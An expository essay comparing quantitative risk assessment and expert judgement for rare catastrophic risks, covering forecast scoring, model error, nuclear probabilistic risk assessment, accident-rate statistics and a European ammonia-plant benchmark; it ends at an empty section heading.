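# Quantitative measurement versus judgement in managing rare, high-impact risks

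## Rare risks and the two ways of managing them

A rare, high-impact risk is the chance of an event so rare that few people or institutions have experienced one, and so harmful that learning by experience is unacceptable. Standard examples are a reactor meltdown, the loss of a crewed spacecraft, the collapse of a large bank, a great earthquake beneath a city and an asteroid strike. In most safety work, people can measure the results of a change and adjust. Road engineers, for example, can count the crashes at a junction, change the layout and count again the next year. People managing rare, high-impact risks cannot do this, so they have to decide how much protection is enough with little or no record to go by.

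People who manage rare risks can take a measurement-driven or a judgement-driven approach. Under a measurement-driven approach, they use numbers derived from data, tests or an explicit model, with stated rules for acting on them. Such a rule often contains a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a stated safeguard or halt is due. For example, a regulator might close any dam with a calculated chance of failure above 1 in 10,000 a year. Under a judgement-driven approach, they rely on the considered opinion of experienced people, and no explicit calculation decides the matter, as when a pilot turns back because the engine sounds wrong.

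Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, distinguishes the two methods by their output, which is either an adjective ("small", or "bigger than" some other risk) or a probability distribution of losses. She accepts adjectives where the remedy is obvious or an emergency leaves no time for anything else, but objects to them for complicated systems. There, people who rate each danger in words cannot compare dangers consistently when dividing one budget among them, and they tend to overlook links between failures. Suppose that each of two backup pumps fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. If a flood disables both, they fail together at least as often as the flood occurs, which may be far more often.

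### Why practice mixes the two

Hardly anyone uses either approach alone. The main quantitative tool for engineered systems is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the chance of an accident by listing the sequences that lead to it and multiplying and adding the probabilities of their steps. Someone first has to judge which sequences to include, because data alone can't determine that. For the probabilities, Paté-Cornell lists five sources: statistics from the system itself, records of similar parts elsewhere, tests, engineering models, and the opinions of experts, which she calls "both essential and controversial". The designers of the first nuclear power plants found their best operating experience in the reactors of US Navy submarines. Applying that experience to power stations required a judgement, though a sensible one, that similar parts would behave the same way in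 both.

Where there are no records, analysts may use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. *The Limits of Expert Knowledge*, a chapter of Douglas Hubbard's book *The Failure of Risk Management*, argues that the vast majority of risk assessments depend at some point on an expert's subjective input, except in fields with large volumes of historical data, such as consumer insurance.

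*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to support them either, and the essay treats advanced AI as different only in degree. AI developers have nonetheless adopted much of the form of measurement, though people still choose what to test and where to set the threshold. Developers run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things relevant to serious harm. Some researchers also measure uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

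### Why rare events resist measurement

The most obvious obstacle is a shortage of cases. Estimating a probability from history requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to count together. Goodwin and Wright point out in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that the class shrinks as the question gets more specific. There are many terrorist attacks of all kinds in a year, for example, but few terrorist kidnappings in a week. The class is empty for an event such as the Gulf Stream ceasing to flow. Some thinkers have doubted that a one-off event has a probability at all. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) lists John Stuart Mill and Keynes among them. It also gives the reply that every event is unique in some respect, so everything depends on how one defines the class.

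Analysts can supplement a sparse accident record with near misses, or precursors, which are events that could have led to an accident but did not. This works only if someone pays attention to them. Several near misses preceded the 2010 blowout of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. According to Paté-Cornell, the crew hoped that because the well had not yet failed catastrophically, it would not do so on their watch.

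A long record has its own weakness, because systems change. A fair die has a known one-in-six chance of landing on each face, so the only uncertainty about the next throw comes from randomness in the process itself, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. If someone may have loaded the die in an unknown way, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Enough throws will remove the epistemic uncertainty, provided the die stays the same. But a bank changes when it enters a new market, and a spacecraft changes when it gets a new heat shield, so their past records become less useful for estimating future risk.

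Another difficulty is that some risks have heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme outcomes are far more common than the bell curve implies. Goodwin and Wright repeat a calculation about the stock market crash of October 1987 by Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability. The fall was 20 standard deviations from the average, which would be expected once in several billion lifetimes of the universe if price changes followed the bell curve. An analyst who fits a curve to all the data fits it mostly to ordinary days, since those supply nearly all the points. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, is meant to avoid this by fitting only the extremes, but the analyst must then decide where the extremes begin. A high cut-off leaves very few points, while a low one includes ordinary days and biases the result.

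Last, people leave some causes off the list entirely. Goodwin and Wright use the term "frame blindness" for looking at a problem from one professional angle and missing what lies outside it. The causes of the American subprime mortgage crisis look obvious in hindsight, but they did not look obvious to people inside the finance industry. More of their usual data would not have helped them, because it was relevant to a different question.

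### What a clean record proves

Often the only evidence about a rare accident is that it has not happened yet. A simple calculation gives the most that one can conclude from this. Let p be the chance of the event in any one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which so clean a record would itself be a surprise, with a chance of only 5%:

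(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. So if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For example, a valve that has opened on command in all of 300 tests has a failure rate below about 1 in 100. Establishing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and establishing a yearly risk below one in a million takes about three million years without the event, on a system that does not change in that time.

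Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make some of these side effects look more common than they are.

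We should expect that overstatement, because the rule of three ignores everything except the count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But doctors know that the old agent causes such a reaction in 0.15% of patients, and they have some reason to expect the new one to be similar. Suppose their best guess is 0.15% and they are 95% sure that the true figure is below 0.75%. If they combine that judgement with the data from the 167 patients using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the upper limit falls to 0.11%. Prior judgement has lowered the limit by a factor of about sixteen with the same data.

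A cautious figure such as 1.8% can make a danger look smaller when it is used as an input to another calculation. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after some 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-alarm rate gave a chance of about 2% that she was ill, while using their best estimate of that rate gave about 5%. The limit gave the lower figure because it assumed more false alarms, which makes any one positive result less likely to be real.

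### Why nobody can score a single forecast of a rare event

Forecasts of common events can be checked against outcomes. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

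In the same article, Brier proposed what is now called the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is usually defined as the average of (f − o)² over all the forecasts, where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version adds the squares for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the days, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Somebody who said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated but scored a worse 0.42, because the score also depends on how well the forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones.

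We can compare one forecast, that a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing next year, with three rival forecasts.

| Stated chance of failure | Score if the dam stands | Score if the dam fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

The four forecasters' figures differ by factors of a hundred or more, yet all four will look almost perfect if the dam stands and badly wrong if it fails. A failure would not necessarily mean they were wrong, because an event with a true chance of 1 in 10,000 does happen occasionally. A single outcome can rule out only a forecast of exactly 0 or exactly 1. Testing a forecast of 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of comparable dams.

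Even with that many cases, the Brier score distinguishes poorly between small probabilities. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event with a true rate of 1 in 1,000. On average, a forecaster who calls it impossible gets a better score than one who says 1 in 400, though an exact forecast would beat both. Jewson recommends a score based on the logarithm of the probability, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls an event impossible, but only once the event happens.

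Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened does not avoid the wait either, because that test favours whoever always predicts disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes a study of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists in which those who predicted extreme outcomes well tended to do worse overall. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) starts from the finding that a forecaster can be well calibrated across the whole range but unreliable about extremes. It therefore checks separately how often the extreme level is passed and how severe the outcomes are when it is.

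### When the argument itself is wrong

The difficulties so far concern data. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raise one that remains when a calculation looks complete. It concerns model error, the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong or leaves something out, as distinct from chance variation within it. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. What the report provides is P(X|A), the chance of X given that the argument is sound. What a decision-maker needs is P(X), and the two are related by

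P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

For example, the model might put the probability of the catastrophe at 10^-9, with a 10^-3 chance that the model is flawed and a 10^-4 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The first product is then almost exactly 10^-9, and the second is 10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7. The total is about 10^-7, a hundred times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is flawed. Making the model more precise would barely change the total. (Ord and colleagues use 10^-3 for both unknowns in their illustration and get just over one in a million.) The same correction would hardly change an estimate of 10%, so the argument matters only for very small estimates.

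To assess whether one in a thousand is a fair figure for the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get. The true rate of flaws could be higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted, or lower in physics, which may be less prone to error than medicine. They also divide mistakes into errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, a mix-up between metric and imperial units. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his time didn't include radioactive heating, which was still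 unknown.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State would set off a runaway conversion of the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 × 10^-9 a year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk limit. The safety case also had a flaw in its reliance on the Earth's long survival under cosmic rays, since nobody would be here to observe a planet that had not survived. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, below 10^-12 a year, so the case shows that experts miss flaws and also that a flaw need not mean danger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*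 (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. One physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10^-40 for that collider, but no human argument is reliable enough to support so small a number.

Extra uncertainty can generally lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of 10^-9 has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning does not rule out acts such as dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove harmless, because where there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as suspect, and the two cancel out. They also suggest making progress by adding arguments that do not share each other's assumptions. The Large Hadron Collider's safety case used three such arguments, each able to hold if the ones before it failed.

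The result depends heavily on P(X|not A). If that term is lowered from 10^-4 to 10^-6 and everything else in the example stays the same, the total falls to 2 × 10^-9, hardly above the model's own figure. If it is raised to 10^-2, the total is 10^-5. No experiment supplies this number, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. The formula is arithmetically sound and useful for exposing overconfident claims, but the figure it produces still depends mainly on judgement rather than measurement.

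### What to do about it: four positions

Paté-Cornell argues for calculating rare risks despite these difficulties. In an article on the "black swan" and the "perfect storm", she complains that people in industry and government use such phrases as excuses to wait for the accident. She writes that quantification does not allow anyone to predict catastrophes, but is meant to support decisions about which signals to monitor, which part to reinforce and how to respond. On this view, an analysis can be useful even if its headline figure is wrong by a factor of ten, as long as it ranks the weak points in roughly the right order. The defence is good for dangers that the analysts thought to include, but weaker for those they missed.

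Hubbard, a consultant on decision analysis, argues that unaided judgement and verbal scales do worse than simple numbers. "Unlikely" can mean 5% to one manager and 30% to another, and a score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot be added to anything or compared with a cost. He recommends that experts practise estimating probabilities, use feedback to correct their overconfidence, and put their estimates into a simple model. However, rare events do not provide that feedback, and how well experts do without it is an empirical question.

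Taleb thinks that estimates in the far tail mislead, and he has criticised banks' risk models most strongly on this point. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he separates whether an event will happen from how large the loss will be, and argues that model error does its harm in estimates of the loss. His book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates this with a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve in which the chance of a loss greater than x times the minimum is x^−α. With the book's value of α = 1.15, the chance of a loss above a cut-off of ten times the minimum is about 7%, and losses above the cut-off average nearly eight times the cut-off. If α is 1.05 instead, a difference that would be easy to miss in a short record, the chance rises only to 9%, but the average rises to 21 times the cut-off. An estimate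 of the probability can therefore be almost right while the estimate of the loss is badly wrong. Taleb would rather limit exposure to such losses than refine the estimate.

He and his co-authors have also attacked forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to put accurate probabilities on world events, as a false guide to extreme risks. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) concede that the organisers of their tournaments chose questions with likelihoods between 10% and 90%, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. But they argue that society cannot prepare for every end-of-the-world scenario, so anyone who chooses which ones deserve precautions is making an unstated probability judgement. That seems right, and it is a reason not to try to do without probabilities, but it is not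 evidence that people can make good estimates of probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, objects instead to the idea that a probability adequately describes a risk. His 2008 textbook is subtitled *Assessing Uncertainties Beyond Expected Values and Probabilities*. A figure of 1 in 10,000 may summarise decades of operating records, or it may be the average of five people's guesses. Aven wants analysts to report, alongside the number, how strong the knowledge behind it is and which assumptions could turn out false. Ord and colleagues would include that doubt in the probability itself, as would a strict Bayesian, who thinks one number should reflect both randomness and ignorance. Paté-Cornell works in the Bayesian tradition, but she allows that a decision-maker may be averse to ambiguity as well as to risk, and may want to treat the two figures of 1 in 10,000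 differently, which a single number does not allow. An official who can see that the knowledge is weak can pay for more tests or build in a wider margin before relying on the figure.

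## How nuclear and chemical engineers calculate the chance of an accident

Engineers who design nuclear and chemical plants try to make sure that no single failure can cause a disaster. They put several layers of protection between a fault and the public, such as automatic shutdown, emergency cooling and a containment building, and they duplicate equipment within the layers. This policy, called defence in depth, makes accidents so rare that most plants never have one, which makes the chance of an accident hard to measure directly. Analysts using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) instead calculate the chance of a meltdown from smaller failures, such as valves sticking and pumps failing to start, which happen often enough to count.

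*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) repeats an early estimate by General Electric. In 1966 the company put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one of its reactors at one in a million a year, because it expected each of three major subsystems to fail only once in a hundred years. One hundredth cubed is one millionth, but multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the subsystems fail independently.

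### Fault trees and event trees

Analysts use two kinds of diagram to keep track of combinations of failures. In a fault tree, they start from the failure of a system and work backwards to its possible causes. In an event tree, they start from something that goes wrong and work forwards, asking at each step whether the next safeguard works.

An imaginary plant has two diesel generators to power its cooling pumps if the electricity grid fails. Each generator fails when needed if its starter is faulty (a chance of 4 in 1,000), its battery is flat (1 in 1,000) or it is out for maintenance (5 in 1,000). Any one of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an "or" gate and adds the probabilities, which gives 1 in 100. (Adding double-counts the rare cases where these problems coincide, but the error is negligible for numbers this small.) The plant loses emergency power only if both generators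 fail, so the analyst joins the two with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities, which gives 1 in 10,000.

That figure goes into an event tree. Suppose the grid fails once in ten years. If the generators run, the plant is safe. If they do not, the grid company has a few hours to restore the supply before the core overheats, and it succeeds eight times in ten. The analyst multiplies the numbers along each branch to get the frequency of each outcome.

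Now suppose that both generators draw on one fuel tank, and that there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that water in the fuel stops them both. This is a common cause, a single event that disables several safeguards at once. It needs its own branch in the fault tree, joined by an "or" gate to the case where the generators fail separately. The chance of losing emergency power becomes 1 in 10,000 plus 5 in 10,000, or 6 in 10,000.

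| What happens after the grid fails | Outcome | Times per year, independent generators | Times per year, shared fuel tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators run | Safe | 0.09999 | 0.09994 |
| Generators fail, grid returns in time | Safe | 0.000008 | 0.000048 |
| Generators fail, grid does not return in time | Core damage | 0.000002 | 0.000012 |

The frequency of core damage rises from once in 500,000 years to about once in 83,000, although each generator is as reliable as before. The error from assuming independence grows with the number of generators. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup generators, and the tsunami of March 2011 disabled twelve of them at once. Raju supposes that each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. Twelve would then fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

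No competent analyst would do that sum today, and a modern PRA includes many common causes. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes the PRA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, which has 4,260 fault trees, 309 event trees and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. It includes 26 earthquake events, 66 internal fires and 350 groups of components that might fail from a shared cause. But its analysts could include only the causes they had thought of, and Wheatley and colleagues point out that nobody can prove such a list complete.

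A Level 1 probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents would damage the reactor core. Level 2 extends the analysis to the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 to the effects on health and the cost. The US regulator's goals are a calculated frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) for core damage and below 1 in a million per reactor-year for a large release.

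### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identified the sequences of events that could melt the core of a typical American reactor and added up their probabilities. The total was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, as quoted in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016). The United States expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, so the study put the chance of a core melt somewhere in the country at one in 200 each year.

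The study soon met criticism, and in 1977 the Commission set up a review under the physicist Harold Lewis. His committee approved of the method but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" the error bounds on its results. In January 1979 the Commission partly withdrew its support. It still accepted fault trees and event trees as tools, but in a statement that Raju quotes, it said it did "not regard as reliable" the study's numerical estimates of the overall risk.

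Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident partly vindicated Rasmussen's team. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, whereas the team had calculated that small leaks and human errors were important contributors to the risk. But *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) says that the accident went as far as a core melt mainly because the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment. Rasmussen's team had not considered this when it estimated the chance that emergency cooling water would fail to arrive.

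### Three core melts, or eight

Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melting in the first 15,000 or so reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate estimated in 1975.

Three accidents is a small number, and some of the difference could be bad luck. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, and λ is the number to be expected in a given period, the chance of exactly x accidents follows the Poisson distribution:

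P(x) = e^−λ λ^x / x!

At the 1975 rate, λ is 15,000/20,000, or 0.75. The chance of no accident is then 47%, of one 35% and of two 13%, which leaves about 4% for three or more. This is evidence against the estimate, but not overwhelming evidence. (Nor is it a 4% chance that the estimate was right. It is the chance of a record this bad if the estimate was right.)

Other authors count more accidents, and the result depends heavily on the count. The last column of this table gives the result for each of their totals.

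| Source | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 0.7% |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | about 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.0001% |

The differences arise partly because three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Raju counts them as three accidents because each reactor contributed its own years of operation to the total, while Rose and Sweeting count them as one because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three. The Poisson formula requires accidents to be independent, and these were not, so the last two rows of the table overstate the evidence against the 1975 figure. If Fukushima counts once, Raju's total falls to six and the chance rises to about 0.01%.

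The studies also differ on how much fuel has to melt for an accident to count. Raju includes two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and one at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. In the 1969 accident, 50 kg of fuel melted. Wheatley and colleagues cite a common definition that requires 1% of the core to melt, and leave all three out. Rose and Sweeting also leave them out, but add an accident at Dumfries in Scotland in 1967 that is not on Raju's list. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no comprehensive historical record of core damage, so researchers have had to compile their own. These records are so small that including the Scottish accident is enough to reduce the chance from 4% to under 1%.

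### Replies on behalf of the estimate

Defenders of the study can object that it was about American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, and that Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Leaving out Chernobyl reduces the count to two accidents. At the 1975 rate, the chance of two or more is about 17%, or a little lower if the operating years of other designs are also left out, so this record is compatible with the estimate.

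A 1981 defence of the study in *Nuclear Technology*, also titled *WASH-1400*, compared the study's predictions with the experience of light-water reactors, including those of the US Navy. It answered the Lewis committee by arguing that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated", and that the study's central estimate could not be too low by more than a factor of four. Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would make the estimate too low by exactly a factor of four, and the larger counts would make it too low by more than that.

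Benjamin and colleagues defend the study differently, arguing that it estimated only the risks its authors knew about. Three Mile Island involved a factor they had left out. Chernobyl began with operators taking wrong actions, which risk analyses of the time did not cover. Only Fukushima came from a known kind of risk, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's estimate of one in 20,000. But a single event is compatible with almost any rate between about 1 in 2,700 and 1 in 600,000, so this is only weak evidence that the estimate was accurate. The risk from all causes matters more to people living near a reactor, and Benjamin and colleagues themselves conclude that in 1975 it was four to ten times the published figure. The factor of ten comes from the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It deserves less weight because a period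 chosen to end soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate.

Ord and colleagues' formula for model error would lead us to expect this pattern, although the correction here is a factor of about four rather than a hundred. Raju has a stronger case against the much lower figures that manufacturers have published for newer designs, such as 5.09 × 10^-7 per reactor-year for the Westinghouse AP1000. He calculates that the accidents that have occurred would be practically impossible if all reactors had shared a rate of 10^-7 or less, and he rejects that hypothesis with a confidence of 1 − 4 × 10^-24.

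His own figure is as open to model error as the industry's. The record also comes from older reactors, so it cannot show what accident rate a new design will achieve. It can show that the industry as a whole never achieved 10^-7, and Raju finds that this holds even if safety improved exponentially over time.

### Near misses as a second source of evidence

Most reactors operating today have been modified since 1979, and if the modifications worked, an average over fifty years overstates the present risk. There have been too few accidents to show a trend, so analysts have turned to near misses. For each near miss, they take the failures that occurred as given and use the plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They add these chances and divide by the total reactor-years of operation. For example, suppose that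 500 reactor-years included no core damage but three near misses, with chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of leading to core damage. The chances add up to 0.0111, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated frequency of about one core-damage accident per 45,000 reactor-years.

Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres from the plant that melted down, was a near miss. The same tsunami flooded it, but one of its four external power lines survived, and the staff used that line to keep control of the reactors.

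Wheatley and colleagues applied the method to American reactors and found that the frequency of core damage fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. For 1969 to 1979 they cite the regulator's figure of 2.3 × 10^-3 per reactor-year. This is 46 times the 1975 estimate, a far larger discrepancy than the one in the accident record. However, treating Three Mile Island as certain to end in core damage inflates such figures. For recent decades they put the American frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000, which agrees with the plants' own PRAs.

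The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chance assigned to each near miss itself comes from a PRA. If the analysts have left out a way for the last safeguard to fail, both figures will be too low. The near misses provide some independent information, since they show what actually goes wrong. In the United States, the regulator's PRA models had not captured 30% of the significant near misses between 2000 and 2010.

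Rose and Sweeting looked for improvement by counting incidents of every size instead of using PRA. In one of their two datasets, the rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. The other showed no clear learning after the first 500 reactor-years. A 60% fall is far smaller than a hundredfold one, but the two results need not conflict, because better backup systems can stop an incident from turning into a meltdown without making incidents rarer. Their data are also patchy. The United States had 54 recorded accidents, compared with about 15 predicted from the rate elsewhere, and they could not tell whether American reactors were less safe or their accidents were reported more fully.

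They also forecast about three core melts in 25 years among the world's 443 reactors, based on a rate of one per 3,700 reactor-years. None occurred in the ten years after Fukushima, but at that rate, the chance of ten years without one is 30%.

### Several teams, one ammonia store

Asking several teams to analyse the same plant and comparing their answers is a quicker way to test PRA than waiting for accidents. If their answers differ by a factor of a thousand, most of them must be badly wrong, whatever the true figure is.

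Chemical engineers, who usually call PRA quantitative risk assessment, have done this more than once. An early exercise on an ammonia store was meant to compare methods and data and to establish the size and sources of the uncertainties, according to one team's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's research database. Its successor, the ASSURANCE project, ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. Seven teams from six European countries studied a plant that stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. They visited it together, and the organisers circulated all questions and answers. Six of the teams then estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. Their estimates differed so much that the organisers had the teams recalculate with agreed figures for inputs such as pipe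 lengths and the number of deliveries a year.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | After agreeing on assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break at the arm that unloads trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Break of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break at the arm that unloads ships | 1,400 | 600 |
| Burst of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |
| Burst of a pressurised storage tank | 26 | 33 |

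Much of the disagreement about pipes came from a misunderstanding about length. One team had assessed 10 metres of the pipe that feeds the store, and another had assessed 1,000 metres. Their estimates were close once they agreed on the length. Estimates for the truck arm still differed, which Lauridsen and colleagues trace to one team that had divided the accident into four causes. Published failure data existed for only one of them, a mechanical break. The team had to guess for the other three, including a truck driving off while still connected, and these guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues report that, apart from this case, the estimates now agreed to within one or two orders of magnitude (factors of 10 to 100), but their figures for ship arms and truck tanks show larger gaps.

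The teams also disagreed about consequences. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the whole tank disappeared instantly, others that the outer concrete wall still held the liquid, and one that 40% of the roof gave way. For the burst of a pressurised tank, one team calculated that planners would have to keep people 570 metres away, while another calculated 3,800 metres.

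Some of these differences shrank when the teams combined all the accidents into one map of risk. Their estimates of the distance at which a resident's yearly risk of death falls to one in a million, a limit that Dutch planners use for new plants, ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. This twofold difference still matters a great deal to someone who owns land between those distances, but it is much smaller than the factors of thousands in the table.

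The six teams also agreed more on how to rank the accidents than on how probable each one was. Four ranked the ship arm accident as the most likely, and according to the report, all six thought the burst of a truck tank was the least likely. The seventh team calculated no probabilities and instead ranked accidents by the number of barriers that would have to fail. Its ranking was nearly the opposite, with the truck tank among the most likely accidents and the ship arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute this to the team counting the barriers without considering how strong each one was. This small but direct comparison between calculated probabilities and a simpler rule favours calculation for ranking accidents.

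Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, reviewed the benchmark exercises together and found that differences of more than three orders of magnitude were common and that some reached six. They conclude that PRA is not accurate in the real world, because a method can't be accurate if competent people using it on the same plant get such different answers. The ASSURANCE teams had less access to plant staff than a real assessment would allow, and Lauridsen and colleagues blame some of the spread on the exercise itself, but large gaps remained when that cause was gone. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of systems, the error ranges that teams gave for their own estimates were much narrower than the spread between teams. An official who sees only one assessment, with its error range, therefore can't tell how far another team's might differ.

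### The case for dropping the calculation

Keith Miller, a British safety consultant, used and developed these models for ten years and then gave them up. He now writes what he calls a well-reasoned argument instead, which sets out the hazards, their causes and the safeguards, and explains why further safeguards would not be worthwhile. British law requires companies to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, but Miller could find nothing in the law that requires them to calculate the risks (*Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, 2018). Regulators have approved safety cases of his that contain no numbers for risk.

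His most serious objection concerns the data. Nearly all recorded leaks are small and come from worn seals and loose gaskets, while major accidents come from causes such as brittle fracture, design errors and mistakes in reconnecting equipment after maintenance. An analyst who fits a curve to all the leaks and extends it to the large ones assumes that small and large leaks have the same causes. This is another case of the heavy-tail problem. Averaging causes a related error. If brittle fracture can happen at only 1% of plants, averaging its recorded frequency over all plants understates the danger at that 1% by a factor of a hundred.

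Miller also thinks one way of modelling leaks has made some plants less safe. Leak databases classify leaks by component, so each flange (a bolted joint between pipes) adds to the calculated risk. Some companies have therefore welded their pipes together to get a lower figure, but flanges make it easier to isolate, inspect and maintain safety equipment.

He also does not accept the usual fallback argument that comparisons between options are sound even though the absolute numbers may be wrong. If the errors in two estimates are independent, the difference between the estimates is more uncertain than either one alone. If both estimates are ten times too high, so is the calculated benefit of choosing one option over the other. These points count against using PRA to decide whether a safeguard is worth its price. They count less against using it to rank options, because two estimates that are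 wrong by the same factor stay in the same order.

The evidence for Miller's alternative is thin. He reports that it has been universally successful and has saved money, but he is describing his own work, and nobody has given seven teams the same plant and compared their well-reasoned arguments. He believes that experts can judge whether an event is plausible but not how probable it is. However, an engineer who dismisses a fatigue crack as implausible has still judged its probability, without stating it. Tetlock and colleagues made the same point about people who choose which disasters to prepare for. Rae and colleagues add that many of the flaws they list are just as likely in assessments without numbers.

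### What engineers still get from it

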